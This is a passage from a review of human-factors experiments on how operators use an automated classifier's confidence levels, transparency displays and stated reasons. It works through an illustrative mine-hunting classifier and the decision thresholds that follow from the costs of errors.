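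Du and colleagues compared different measures of an automatic detector's accuracy in an experiment with 60 participants. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and had to report any person who appeared in four drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time and lost half a second whenever they switched. The detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person, and participants had to decide whether checking the photographs was worth interrupting the joystick task. Those who knew the detector's predictive values or overall success rate relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates.

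The good result for the overall rate may not apply where targets are rare. In the seabed example, the overall rate is 90%, but about two-thirds of the alarms are false. A supervisor who read 90% as the chance that an alarm was right would greatly overestimate that chance. Predictive values avoid this mistake, but engineers must recalculate them whenever the detector moves to waters with more or fewer mines.

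Knocton and colleagues disclosed the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus the correct rejection rate and so is one of the figures that helped least in Du and colleagues' experiment. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing predictive values next, such as the percentage of alarms that are right. If 5% of objects at sea were mines, about 25% of the program's alarms would be right at the low setting and 16% at the high setting, compared with 87% and 79% in the laboratory.

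Du and colleagues review earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people who were monitoring several tasks that an automatic system caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, but this seemed to have no benefit. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) did find a benefit with an aid that identified soldiers as "friendly" or "unknown". "Friendly" was always correct, but an "unknown" soldier could be a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Participants who knew the aid's predictive value trusted and relied on it more appropriately than those who didn't.

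A predictive value is more specific than an overall rate because it depends on the system's answer. In the study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, only one of the system's possible answers was uncertain, so one figure was enough. A fused probability is more specific still because it also depends on the readings for the object in question. Two objects with fused probabilities of 35% and 95% can both set off the mine alarm, and the predictive value would be the same for both.

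### How closely people follow a percentage

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, the students saw an aid's estimate of the probability that the image contained an enemy target. The estimate was 25%, 50% or 75%, displayed as a coloured bar with the number on it. The aid was well calibrated, since targets were present in 25%, 50% and 75% of these images respectively. The students then decided whether there was a target and learned whether they were right.

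Spain and Bliss report how often the students said there was a target and how often they said so when there was none. These averages are enough to calculate how many of the students' answers were right. The table covers the high-quality images, with 24 at each level.

| Displayed estimate | Images with a target | Images the students reported as targets | Reported a target when there was none | Right answers | Right answers from following the bar |
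|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss conclude that the students calibrated their compliance to the system's confidence. The students reported targets about as often as the bar suggested, a habit psychologists call probability matching, but this isn't the best way to use a probability. Someone who always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time. The students were right 70% of the time at both levels, even though they had also seen the images.

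The loss of accuracy is clearer with the low-quality images. At 75%, students reported a target about as often when there was none as when there was one, so they seem to have got almost no information from the images. They would have been right most often if they had always answered "target", but they were right only 62 to 66% of the time.

Spain and Bliss describe the rise in false alarms at higher confidence as a form of automation bias, in which people use a system's output as a substitute for thinking, but the rise alone doesn't show this. A person who uses the probability correctly should report targets more readily when a target is more probable, which produces more false alarms on images without one. If only correct answers mattered, the students followed the bar too little. On a real ship, a false alarm and a missed mine have very different consequences, and the best threshold for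 reporting a target would depend on them.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence of misplaced trust. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, but showed both groups the same percentages. When the images were low-quality and the estimate was 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for the others. An estimate of 50% gives no reason to prefer either answer, however advanced the aid is. A supervisor may therefore give the same fused probability more weight if the manufacturer describes its classifier as advanced.

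### Words, colours and graphics

Displays also differ in what their percentage refers to. In the icing experiment, it was the aid's confidence in its own advice, so a low value meant that the advice was uncertain. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, it was the probability of a target, so 25% meant that a target was fairly unlikely, and 50% was the most uncertain value. An unlabelled "5%" on a seabed display could mean either that the object is almost certainly harmless or that its classification is very uncertain.

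Colour can cause similar confusion. Spain and Bliss used red for 75%, orange for 50% and yellow for 25%, so red meant a probable target. On a display of confidence in advice, many people would take red to mean they shouldn't trust the advice. Price notes that people perceive colours quickly but need context to know whether red is good or bad.

Alarms can also express confidence in words. A likelihood alarm has two or more grades, such as "caution" for a possible target and "warning" for a probable one. Du and colleagues report that people generally trust and follow the higher grades more, citing experiments by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) and by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), among others.

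The earlier reliability table, with its 1,000 objects and 50 mines, shows what this could mean at sea. Suppose the alarm sounds "caution" for a fused probability between 20% and 80%, and "warning" above 80%.

| Alarm | Objects | Mines | Share that were mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm above 20% | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| Caution, 20 to 80% | 170 | 30 | 18% |
| Warning, above 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

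The grades help a supervisor decide what to inspect first, because a warning is more than twice as likely as a caution to be a mine. But if she started ignoring cautions, she would miss 38 of the 50 mines (the 30 marked "caution" and the 8 that set off no alarm). The words also hide the classifier's poor calibration. "Warning" sounds as if the object is probably a mine, but 60% of the warnings are false, and the display gives no percentage that she could compare with the results of past inspections.

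Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) followed up the study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands by testing graphical displays. According to Du and colleagues, Neyedli's team showed the aid's predictive values as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a field of scattered marks whose mixture represents the proportion. They also varied whether the reliability information was integrated with the aid's identification or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and had higher sensitivity when the information was integrated and when it was shown as a mesh. Integration probably helps because people who must decide quickly may not look at a separate gauge.

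Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) had less success when they gave participants simulated sonar returns with rings that showed how likely each was to be a target. Du and colleagues report that the rings did not seem to improve participants' overall ability to distinguish targets from noise. This is discouraging for mine hunting, because the invented example suggests that this kind of case-by-case information should raise people's sensitivity.

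Price found no benefit from confidence displays in a very different task, choosing a prescription drug plan with an automated adviser. Price designed displays that showed confidence as a number, a bar, a pie chart, a colour, an evaluative category or a facial expression, and first measured how much attention each required. A second experiment tested how confidence displays affected trust and decisions. The type of display had no effect on trust, and people who saw no confidence information trusted the adviser about as much, and performed about as well, as those who saw it.

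Differences between the tasks may explain some of these conflicting results. Price's participants received feedback after every choice, so even those without a confidence display could learn how reliable the adviser was. They also had to compare plans on many features, and Price argues that extra information helps little when a person's attention is already fully occupied. Spain and Bliss's students, by contrast, saw each image for only one second, so they had little evidence of their own, and the bar supplied much of what they needed. The pilots were busy too, but their aid was wrong 30% of the time, a wrong response could end in a stall, and the simulator soon showed whether a response had worked.

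The studies also used different comparison groups. McGuirl and Sarter compared case-by-case confidence with an overall figure, the choice a designer of a classifier's display usually faces. Spain and Bliss compared their aid with no aid at all, so their experiment can't show how much the percentage added to plain advice. Price recommends testing a confidence display against a group without one before putting it into use, because accurate confidence figures are hard to produce and may not change anyone's decisions.

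## How supervisors use the reasons behind a classification

A supervisor who sees only "60% confident" knows to be careful but not what to check. The reasons behind the classification might give her something specific to examine. If she learns that most of the support for "mine" came from the sonar, she can look at the sonar image again and decide whether she agrees. In experiments, reasons have helped people accept correct advice more reliably than they have helped people catch wrong advice.

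### Fighter pilots and past sensor readings

In the test closest to the seabed task, published in 2014, fighter pilots classified objects using three displays. The first gave written information about the object. The second added a class suggested by an automated aid. The third also showed a graphic of the sensor values behind the suggestion, alongside past values and their uncertainty.

For an object on the seabed, such a graphic might show a magnetometer reading of 40 units next to the usual ranges for past objects, say 30 to 60 for mines, 10 to 90 for scrap and 0 to 5 for rocks. The supervisor could see at a glance that the object is probably not a rock, but couldn't tell from this reading whether it is a mine or scrap.

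The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the richest display, and trusted it most. They took longer with either version of the aid than without it, and reported a slightly higher workload with the richest display. They were no more confident in their decisions. In a questionnaire, they generally said they expected the aid to make them faster and better after more training with it.

However, the graphic gave pilots evidence as well as an explanation, so a pilot who ignored the aid's suggestion could still have worked out the class by comparing the values with the past ranges. The number of correct classifications also doesn't show whether pilots caught more of the aid's mistakes or accepted more of its correct suggestions.

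### Levels of transparency

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this kind of disclosure transparency. Many use a scheme with three cumulative levels that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014.

| Level | What the operator sees | Invented example for the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal and intention | "Sorting mines from harmless objects. Advice: treat this one as a mine." |
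| 2 | The reasoning behind the advice | "Sonar +11, magnetometer +9, camera −3, prior −13" |
| 3 | What the system expects if the operator follows the advice | "An inspection would take two hours and has a 72% chance of finding a mine." |

Researchers adapt the transparency levels to each task, so "high transparency" can mean a bar graph in one experiment and a paragraph of text in another. The confidence levels in the previous section could count as part of Level 3, but some researchers keep them separate because these show how likely the advice is to be right without showing how the system reached it.

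### Choosing between two vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested reasons and confidence levels in one experiment. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, weighted, for example, 45%, 45% and 10%. Conditions on a vehicle's route, such as rain, could raise or lower its scores. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they were right.

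With low transparency, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each score. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the aid considered better on each score, and bar graphs of how it had calculated them. A symbol marked every condition that the aid had taken into account, along with the amount it had added or subtracted. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the two. (In a tenth of the cases where the advice was right, the graph contained a mistake too small to change the answer. This discouraged students from rejecting the advice as soon as they saw any error.)

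About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They knew that these labels meant 60% and 90% confidence, and the figures were accurate. The last column below is calculated from the two rates and the aid's 75% accuracy.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 82% |
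| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 87% |
| Low transparency, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83% |
| High transparency, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 87% |

(The paper's summary of averages gives the acceptance rates for low and high transparency the wrong way round. Its detailed results, used here, agree with its statistical tests.)

High transparency helped students accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice, so the rise in d′ reflects a better ability to tell the two apart, not just a greater willingness to agree. But they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the graph contained evidence of every mistake. Presumably they often read the graph without comparing it with the map. A graph that leaves out the rain matches the wrong recommendation because both come from the same faulty calculation.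 A ledger of sensor evidence can hide a classifier's mistake in the same way.

The students had also practised on 20 missions without the aid, and were right in about 83% of them. With low transparency, the aid made them about two seconds faster but no more accurate. With high transparency, they were more accurate and another second faster. They also found the work slightly easier, and their trust in the aid rose, but only from 2.4 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

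### Adding the aid's confidence

Students who saw the aid's confidence did no better overall than those who didn't, but they did use it. The table below covers only the students who saw it. Its last three rows are calculated from the rates and the numbers of right and wrong recommendations at each level.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
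| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Correct choices, low transparency | 81% | 86% |
| Correct choices, high transparency | 83% | 90% |
| Correct choices from accepting everything | 60% | 90% |

High confidence made the students more likely to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a low confidence level alone never justified rejecting it, but was a reason to check the map and the graph more carefully. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, by contrast, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who automatically rejected it were usually correct. This difference may be why the confidence display helped the pilots but not the students.

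The students arguably relied on the aid too little, even though their lower rejection rate under high confidence looks like overreliance. With low transparency, they were right in 86% of the "highly confident" cases and would have been right in 90% if they had accepted all of the aid's classifications.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft expected people to look at the graph when confidence was low, so that reasons and confidence together would help more than either alone. They found no sign of this, but they suggest that it might still happen when people are also doing other work and can't study every graph.

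Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures. Their participants steered a simulated ship clear of another vessel, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. Half of the 56 students in one experiment saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They followed 75% of its advice to turn, compared with 72% for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how safely they steered.

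The confidence figures in that experiment were not very informative, however.

| Difficulty of the case | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 to 80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70 to 74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65 to 69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The aid's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, but its stated confidence varied by only 15 percentage points. Someone who saw 67% in one case and 77% in another would not have guessed that the first piece of advice was barely better than a coin toss and the second was certain to be right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-calibrated confidence.

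### Explaining the rule beforehand

In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues explained the aid in advance instead of case by case. Under the navigation rules in their task, ships were supposed to pass behind each other, which generally meant turning right, so advice to turn left could look like a mistake. They changed the aid to weigh this rule along with safety and efficiency, and told the 72 participants that it did so. The participants followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left.

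In principle, this kind of explanation could help a great deal. Someone who knows that the aid has already accounted for the rule does not need to correct for it herself. Likewise, a supervisor who knows that the fused probability already includes the 5% prior would not lower it again to account for the rarity of mines.

The evidence that the explanation worked is shaky. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% with an earlier experiment in which people didn't receive the explanation, but the aid's calculation also changed between the two experiments. They give two figures for how often people in the earlier experiment followed advice to turn left, 48% and 63%, and if 63% is the right comparison, nothing improved. The participants who received the explanation weren't good at telling right advice from wrong either. They followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the incorrect advice,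 although each of them saw only four incorrect recommendations.

### Pooled results

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of six experiments with the two-vehicle task. On average, high transparency increased d′, sped up correct decisions, reduced perceived workload and raised trust. It also made people accept correct advice more often and lean further towards agreeing, but had no reliable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. This agrees with the 2024 results, which are among the six. All the experiments come from one research group and use one kind of task, so the pattern is well established for students choosing vehicles but less certain elsewhere.

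Broader reviews disagree about whether transparency improves performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined results from many tasks. Pharmer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that meta-analysis, report that it found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that transparency made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because ten studies of different tasks may vary too much to give a clear average.

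Tests with professionals are hard to summarise too. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list it among studies of experts that generally favour transparency. But Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, say it found that operators performed worse with more information as the automation became more capable. One possible explanation is that making a single automated component transparent is fairly simple, but doing so for a whole control room changes people's roles and how they share the work.

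### Letting people ask for reasons

If people often ignore reasons that are always on display, they might pay more attention to reasons they ask for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two of the pooled experiments. The experiments had 73 and 88 students, and the aid was right 80% of the time. In some missions, the students could choose between low and high transparency.

Participants chose high transparency in only 39% of the missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for the reasons and 12 asked every time. Those who varied their choice asked more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions for which they wanted reasons at 5.5 out of 10, and the others at 3.9.

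Choosing between the two levels didn't help students use the advice any better than having either one imposed on them. The experiments couldn't show whether students used the reasons well when they asked for them, because they asked mainly in hard cases, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

How difficult a case looks may be a poor guide to whether a supervisor needs the reasons behind a classification. A clear sonar image of an anchor that resembles a mine would look easy, so she would probably not ask for the reasons and would miss the classifier's mistake.

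The second experiment also suggests that people need practice to use reasons well. In the first 50 missions, students with high transparency were no better than those with low transparency at telling right advice from wrong, but in the last 50 they were better. A half-hour experiment may therefore underestimate how well an experienced supervisor could use a ledger.

### Giving reasons without advice

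Perhaps seeing the classifier's answer discourages people from checking it. Once a display shows the label "mine", a supervisor may read the sensor evidence as support for that label instead of judging the evidence independently. One remedy would be to show her only the evidence and let her classify the object herself.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. In the study, 142 students chose vehicles in 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. One group saw no extra information, another saw bar graphs of the final scores, and a third saw the graphs and how the system had calculated the scores. Some of these calculations contained mistakes.

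Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. When they had a recommendation, those who also saw the bar graphs did better, choosing correctly in 91% of missions. Without a recommendation, the graphs made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra information helps only when it comes with a recommendation. Their data don't establish this, because their direct test of whether the benefit depended on the recommendation found no significant difference.

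After each mission, the two groups with graphs also had to say whether the system's information was accurate. They answered correctly in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The recommendation reduced their scrutiny by only about one case in a hundred, a small loss compared with four more correct choices.

Withholding advice looks better when a mistake develops quickly. In the icing study with 27 airline pilots, inaccurate information was more harmful when the display told pilots what to do (a command display) than when it showed where the ice was (a status display). It was also especially harmful in unfamiliar kinds of icing. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can perhaps check that against how the aircraft is handling, but a pilot told to move the controls has little to check. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

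The classification "mine" is a status, while "send the divers" is a command. The icing results therefore suggest caution about displays that replace a classification with a command, but they don't justify hiding the classification from the supervisor.

### Sensor weights in a maintenance task

Unlike the vehicle experiments, the simulated maintenance task by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues used a classifier that combines sensors. The classifier judged whether a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, slightly faulty or failing. The original model used 68 features computed from 17 sensors. To make the task manageable, the researchers reduced this to five features for each component and set the weights in each case with their own formula.

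The participants were 24 chemical engineering students, who each judged 48 cases, 12 with each of four displays.

- The basic display showed the classifier's answer, the sensor readings and a table for converting readings into probabilities.
- The second added a chart of how much weight each feature had in the answer.
- The third added rules instead, in the form "if this reading is above that threshold, then the component is in this state".
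- The fourth added both.

The classifier was wrong in eight of the 48 cases. In four it used the wrong features, and in the other four it gave too much weight to a reading that was likely to be noisy. None of the displays significantly improved the students' judgements, their use of the classifier's right answers or their rejection of its wrong ones, even though a chart of weights should have been ideal for exposing both kinds of mistake. The displays didn't significantly change trust, confidence, workload or speed either.

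The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw two wrong answers per display, so the rejection rate for each display is based on only 48 cases, and chance alone could move it by more than ten percentage points in either direction. When the weights were shown, the odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high as with the basic display. If the weights had no effect, a difference that large would arise only about 6% of the time.

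There may also be a simpler explanation. The researchers had taught the students to calculate the answer themselves by reading five values off graphs, looking up the probabilities and averaging them. Students who did this properly could compare their result with the classifier's answer without needing the weights. If they skipped the calculation, they could see that a feature had a weight of 0.3, but would still have to read the sensor's value to know whether that weight was justified.

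### Recognising a wrong explanation

In most experiments, people judge the advice, and the results don't show whether they noticed anything wrong with the reasons. In an experiment on displays for air combat, participants answered direct questions about the reasons. The displays combined data from several sources to show the type, speed and direction of hostile aircraft. They explained the threat from each aircraft by showing where its missiles could reach, using text, graphics or both. The designers based the scenarios on discussions with British military aircrew.

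In one part of the study, participants picked out the most threatening of three aircraft. In another, they judged whether the explanation for a single aircraft was correct, and they could not identify the wrong explanations when they were presented as text. People who received explanations also remembered the hostile aircraft less well than people who saw only the basic display. They may have focused on the explanation and studied the situation less.

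A written sentence may be hard to check because it leaves out the geometry. A pilot who reads "The aircraft can't reach you yet" has nothing to measure, but a line on a map marking the range of its missiles lets her see whether she has crossed it. Similarly, "the sonar image is typical of a mine" is hard to check unless the display also shows the image and some images of past mines.

More graphics aren't always better, though. *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* compared displays that drew these missile zones and found that the best explanation depended on what the pilot was trying to do. Pilots attacked most successfully when they could see the zones for both their own aircraft and the enemy's. They evaded most successfully when they saw only the enemy's, even though they understood the situation best with both.

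### When two sensors disagree

Conflict between sensors is perhaps the easiest reason for doubt for a supervisor to act on, but she still has to decide which sensor to believe. *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (Bliss, Fallon and colleagues, 2005) studied this with 15 pairs of pilots in simulated flight. Each crew had two pictures of the weather ahead, one from onboard radar and one from NEXRAD, a network of radars on the ground, and had to decide whether to fly around the weather or through it.

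The pilots were cautious and often chose to go around the weather. When the onboard radar and NEXRAD displays differed, they trusted the onboard radar more but still used NEXRAD to improve their overall awareness of the situation. Being further from the weather reduced that awareness and increased their workload.

The crews thus fused the pictures themselves, giving most of the weight to one sensor. No classifier combined the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how the crews would have reacted to a single fused answer labelled "sensors disagree". A fused answer would also have hidden the information they needed to choose between the pictures. Bliss and colleagues note that some weather displays update every minute or two and others much less often, and that pilots may wrongly assume all the data are equally fresh. If one picture is ten minutes old, the two may disagree only because the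 storm has moved. A display that reports a conflict should therefore probably also give the age of each reading and anything else that might explain the difference.

### The cost of checking

One account of these mixed results is that reasons help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. Most people need several minutes to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to check whether 89 and 97 are correct. An explanation such as "I considered the last digit, and gave it a weight of 0.4" would be quick to read but wouldn't help anyone check the answer.

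Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 classifications, 20 of which are wrong. For simplicity, there are only two classes, and checking a reason never leads her to reject a correct classification.

| What she does | Time | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | None | 20 |
| Classifies each object herself, two minutes each, 90% right | 200 minutes | 10 |
| Checks a reason that exposes 12 of the 20 mistakes, 15 seconds each | 25 minutes | 8 |
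| Reads a reason that exposes no mistakes, 15 seconds each | 25 minutes | 20 |

The reasons in the last two rows may look equally good to her. "Sonar +11" is short and may be perfectly faithful to the classifier, but she can't tell from it whether the sonar evidence should have counted for 11 decibans. She can judge by eye whether the outlined part of an image resembles a mine. The account also fits Warren and colleagues' experiment on news claims, where readers could check the evidence directly and explanations made little difference.

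Gegoff and colleagues' results give the account some support. Students who saw only the system's final scores took 19.9 seconds on average to make a correct choice, while those who also saw the calculation took 15.7 seconds. The fuller display contained more to read, but it let students check a total by looking for a missing or incorrect step instead of redoing the sum. The two groups were about equally accurate, so in this case easier checking made students faster but not more accurate.

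This account is incomplete, because people also have to bother to check. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues draw on theories of attention which hold that people examine information when they expect it to be worth the effort. When advice is right 80% of the time, most checks find no error, and a person may soon stop making them. In the vehicle experiments, the graphs made mistakes fairly easy to find, but people still rejected no more of the wrong advice.

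They can find such mistakes when asked to. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, students correctly judged whether the information was accurate in more than nine out of ten missions, while answering "accurate" every time would have been right in about two-thirds. A display could show a supervisor a similar question before she accepts a classification, such as whether the outlined shape really looks like a mine. Gegoff and colleagues asked everyone who saw the graphs, so their experiment doesn't show whether asking the question led people to reject more wrong advice, or how long they would keep answering it carefully.

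## Combining the explanation with one's own judgement and the cost of error

After checking the classifier's reasons, a supervisor still has to decide what to do about the object. The right decision depends on the probability of a mine and the cost of each kind of error. Using a fused probability accurately therefore means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, given all the information about the object from both the classifier and the supervisor.

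A supervisor can agree that an object is probably harmless and still be right to search it. Suppose ten objects each have a 10% probability of being a mine, and missing a mine is as bad as 20 needless searches. The classifier labels all ten "harmless" and is right about nine of them on average. Leaving all ten alone would be as bad, on average, as 20 needless searches, whereas searching them all would waste only nine. The supervisor should search, even though her decision would count as wrong nine times out of ten in an experiment that measures how often supervisors accept correct labels.

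### The threshold for acting

Write p for the probability of a mine, F for the cost of a false alarm (a needless search) and M for the cost of a miss. Each cost is what the error adds to the cost of the right decision. Searching then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving the object alone has an expected cost of p × M. The supervisor should search when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

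p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048. In odds, the threshold is F/M, which converts easily into decibans for comparison with the ledger's total. The table applies the threshold to the two probabilities from the scrap-metal example, 72% if the sensors are treated as independent and 44% after correcting for their overlap.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | In decibans | Decision at 44% | Decision at 72% |
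|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 needless searches | 4.8% | −13.0 | Search | Search |
| 1 needless search | 50% | 0 | Leave | Search |
| A third of a needless search | 75% | +4.8 | Leave | Leave |

An explanation improves this decision only if it can move the probability across the threshold. With equal costs, an explanation that revealed the overlap would reduce the expected cost by 0.12 of a needless search, from 0.56 for searching at 44% to 0.44 for leaving the object. In the other two rows it would not reduce the expected cost, however faithful it was and however well the supervisor understood it, though it could still help her choose which object to search first. The possible sonar fault that lowered the probability from 72% to 53% would not change the decision in any row.

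A supervisor who is short of time should therefore read the explanations for objects near the threshold. When a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless search, those objects have probabilities of a few percent and are not the ones the classifier labels as mines. In the example, even the 5% prior is just above the threshold, so the sensors are useful only for ruling objects out.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If only 30% of the objects marked "72%" are mines, or if the ship has moved to waters with fewer mines, the supervisor has to correct the probability before she compares it with the threshold.

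### Counting the photograph twice

The 72% already includes the camera's photograph, which halved the odds of a mine. Suppose the supervisor looks at the photograph, sees that it looks more like a harmless object, and halves the odds again. They fall from 48 to 19 to 24 to 19, which is a probability of 56%. If the threshold is 60%, she will now leave an object that she should search. (The threshold is 60% when a needless search costs one and a half times as much as a miss, perhaps because another ship will sweep the same water the next day.)

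Counting the prior twice does more damage. The 72% already reflects the fact that only 5% of such objects are mines, so a supervisor who adjusts for this again ends up at 12%.

An attribution can keep a supervisor from counting a photograph twice, because the entry "camera −3" shows that the classifier has already counted it, and by how much. If she disagrees with the entry, she should replace it with her own value instead of adding a second one.

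| What the supervisor does | Total, in decibans | Probability of a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the ledger | +4.0 | 72% |
| Subtracts another 3 for the photograph | +1.0 | 56% |
| Replaces the camera's −3 with her own estimate of −6 | +1.0 | 56% |
| Replaces it with 0, because the photograph is too blurred to use | +7.0 | 83% |

The second and third rows have the same total, but only the third is justified, and only if she has good reason to think the photograph is stronger evidence than the classifier assumed. She couldn't make this replacement from the 72% alone.

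She might, however, misread "Camera −3" as a warning that the camera disagrees, and therefore as a reason to lower the total. The correct procedure would be easy if the display let her edit the entry and then recalculated the total, much as Horizon's operators could discount a report and repeat the fusion.

### The best possible combination

A supervisor may also know something that the classifier doesn't, such as where fishing boats dump their scrap. Together they could then do better than either alone. If their errors are independent, and the classifier reports how strong its evidence is, the best they can achieve is

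d′ of the pair = √[(d′ of the person)² + (d′ of the classifier)²]

Two partners who each have a d′ of 2 could reach 2.8 together if their errors were independent. But a person and a classifier that examine the same photograph will probably share some mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible d′ is 2.3, and if they always make the same errors, it stays at 2.

Many aids answer only yes or no. For these, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model in 1985. The aid answers first, and the person then demands less evidence of her own to agree with it than to contradict it. If the aid's answer leaves a probability q that the object is a mine, she should search when

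likelihood ratio of her own evidence > (F/M) × (1 − q)/q

If the aid is right 93% of the time, whichever answer it gives, then q is 0.07 after it answers "harmless". If a miss and a needless search are equally bad, she should overrule the aid only if her own evidence favours a mine by more than 13 to 1. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, the required ratio falls to 0.66, so she should search even if her own evidence slightly favours "harmless".

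### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with these ideals in three experiments, each with 36 to 40 participants recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with a split of about 52 to 48. For some images they had an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". After each image, participants learned whether they were right. They were paid a flat 10 Australian dollars, and in the third experiment they also earned points, but no extra money.

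On average, participants classified about 84% of the images correctly alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid and about 97% with the ideal combination. Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ that several simpler strategies would have produced. The table gives the difference between each strategy's d′ and the d′ participants achieved, pooled across all three experiments.

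| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both opinions by how sensitive each partner is (the ideal) | +1.00 |
| Weight both opinions equally | +0.92 |
| Use the best contingent criteria with yes-or-no advice | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either partner does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better partner | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

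The second row shows that giving both opinions equal weight would have been almost as good as the ideal.

Displaying the numbers for the strength of evidence brought no measurable benefit. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that displayed them, and by 0.55 in the one that didn't. Yet given how Bartlett and McCarley generated the numbers, one below 0.5 would appear with about 14% of the images but with two-thirds of those the aid got wrong. A participant who used their own judgement for the images with numbers below 0.5 and copied the aid's answer for the rest would have been right more than 95% of the time.

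The numbers may have been hard to interpret, because participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not that 0.2 meant 65% and 2.1 meant over 99%. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) therefore tested other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence. People performed about equally well with each format, and still far below the ideal. This is a reason to doubt that the ledger would help, because its entries are likelihood ratios in another form.

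The contingent-criterion model fits the 2017 results if people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. The best criterion (c) was −1.19 after the aid answered "orange" and +1.19 after "blue", but participants averaged −0.54 and +0.60. In effect, they treated the aid's answer as worth 5 or 6 decibans of evidence instead of 11, as if it were right a little under 80% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues' students similarly rejected too much of their aid's high-confidence advice.

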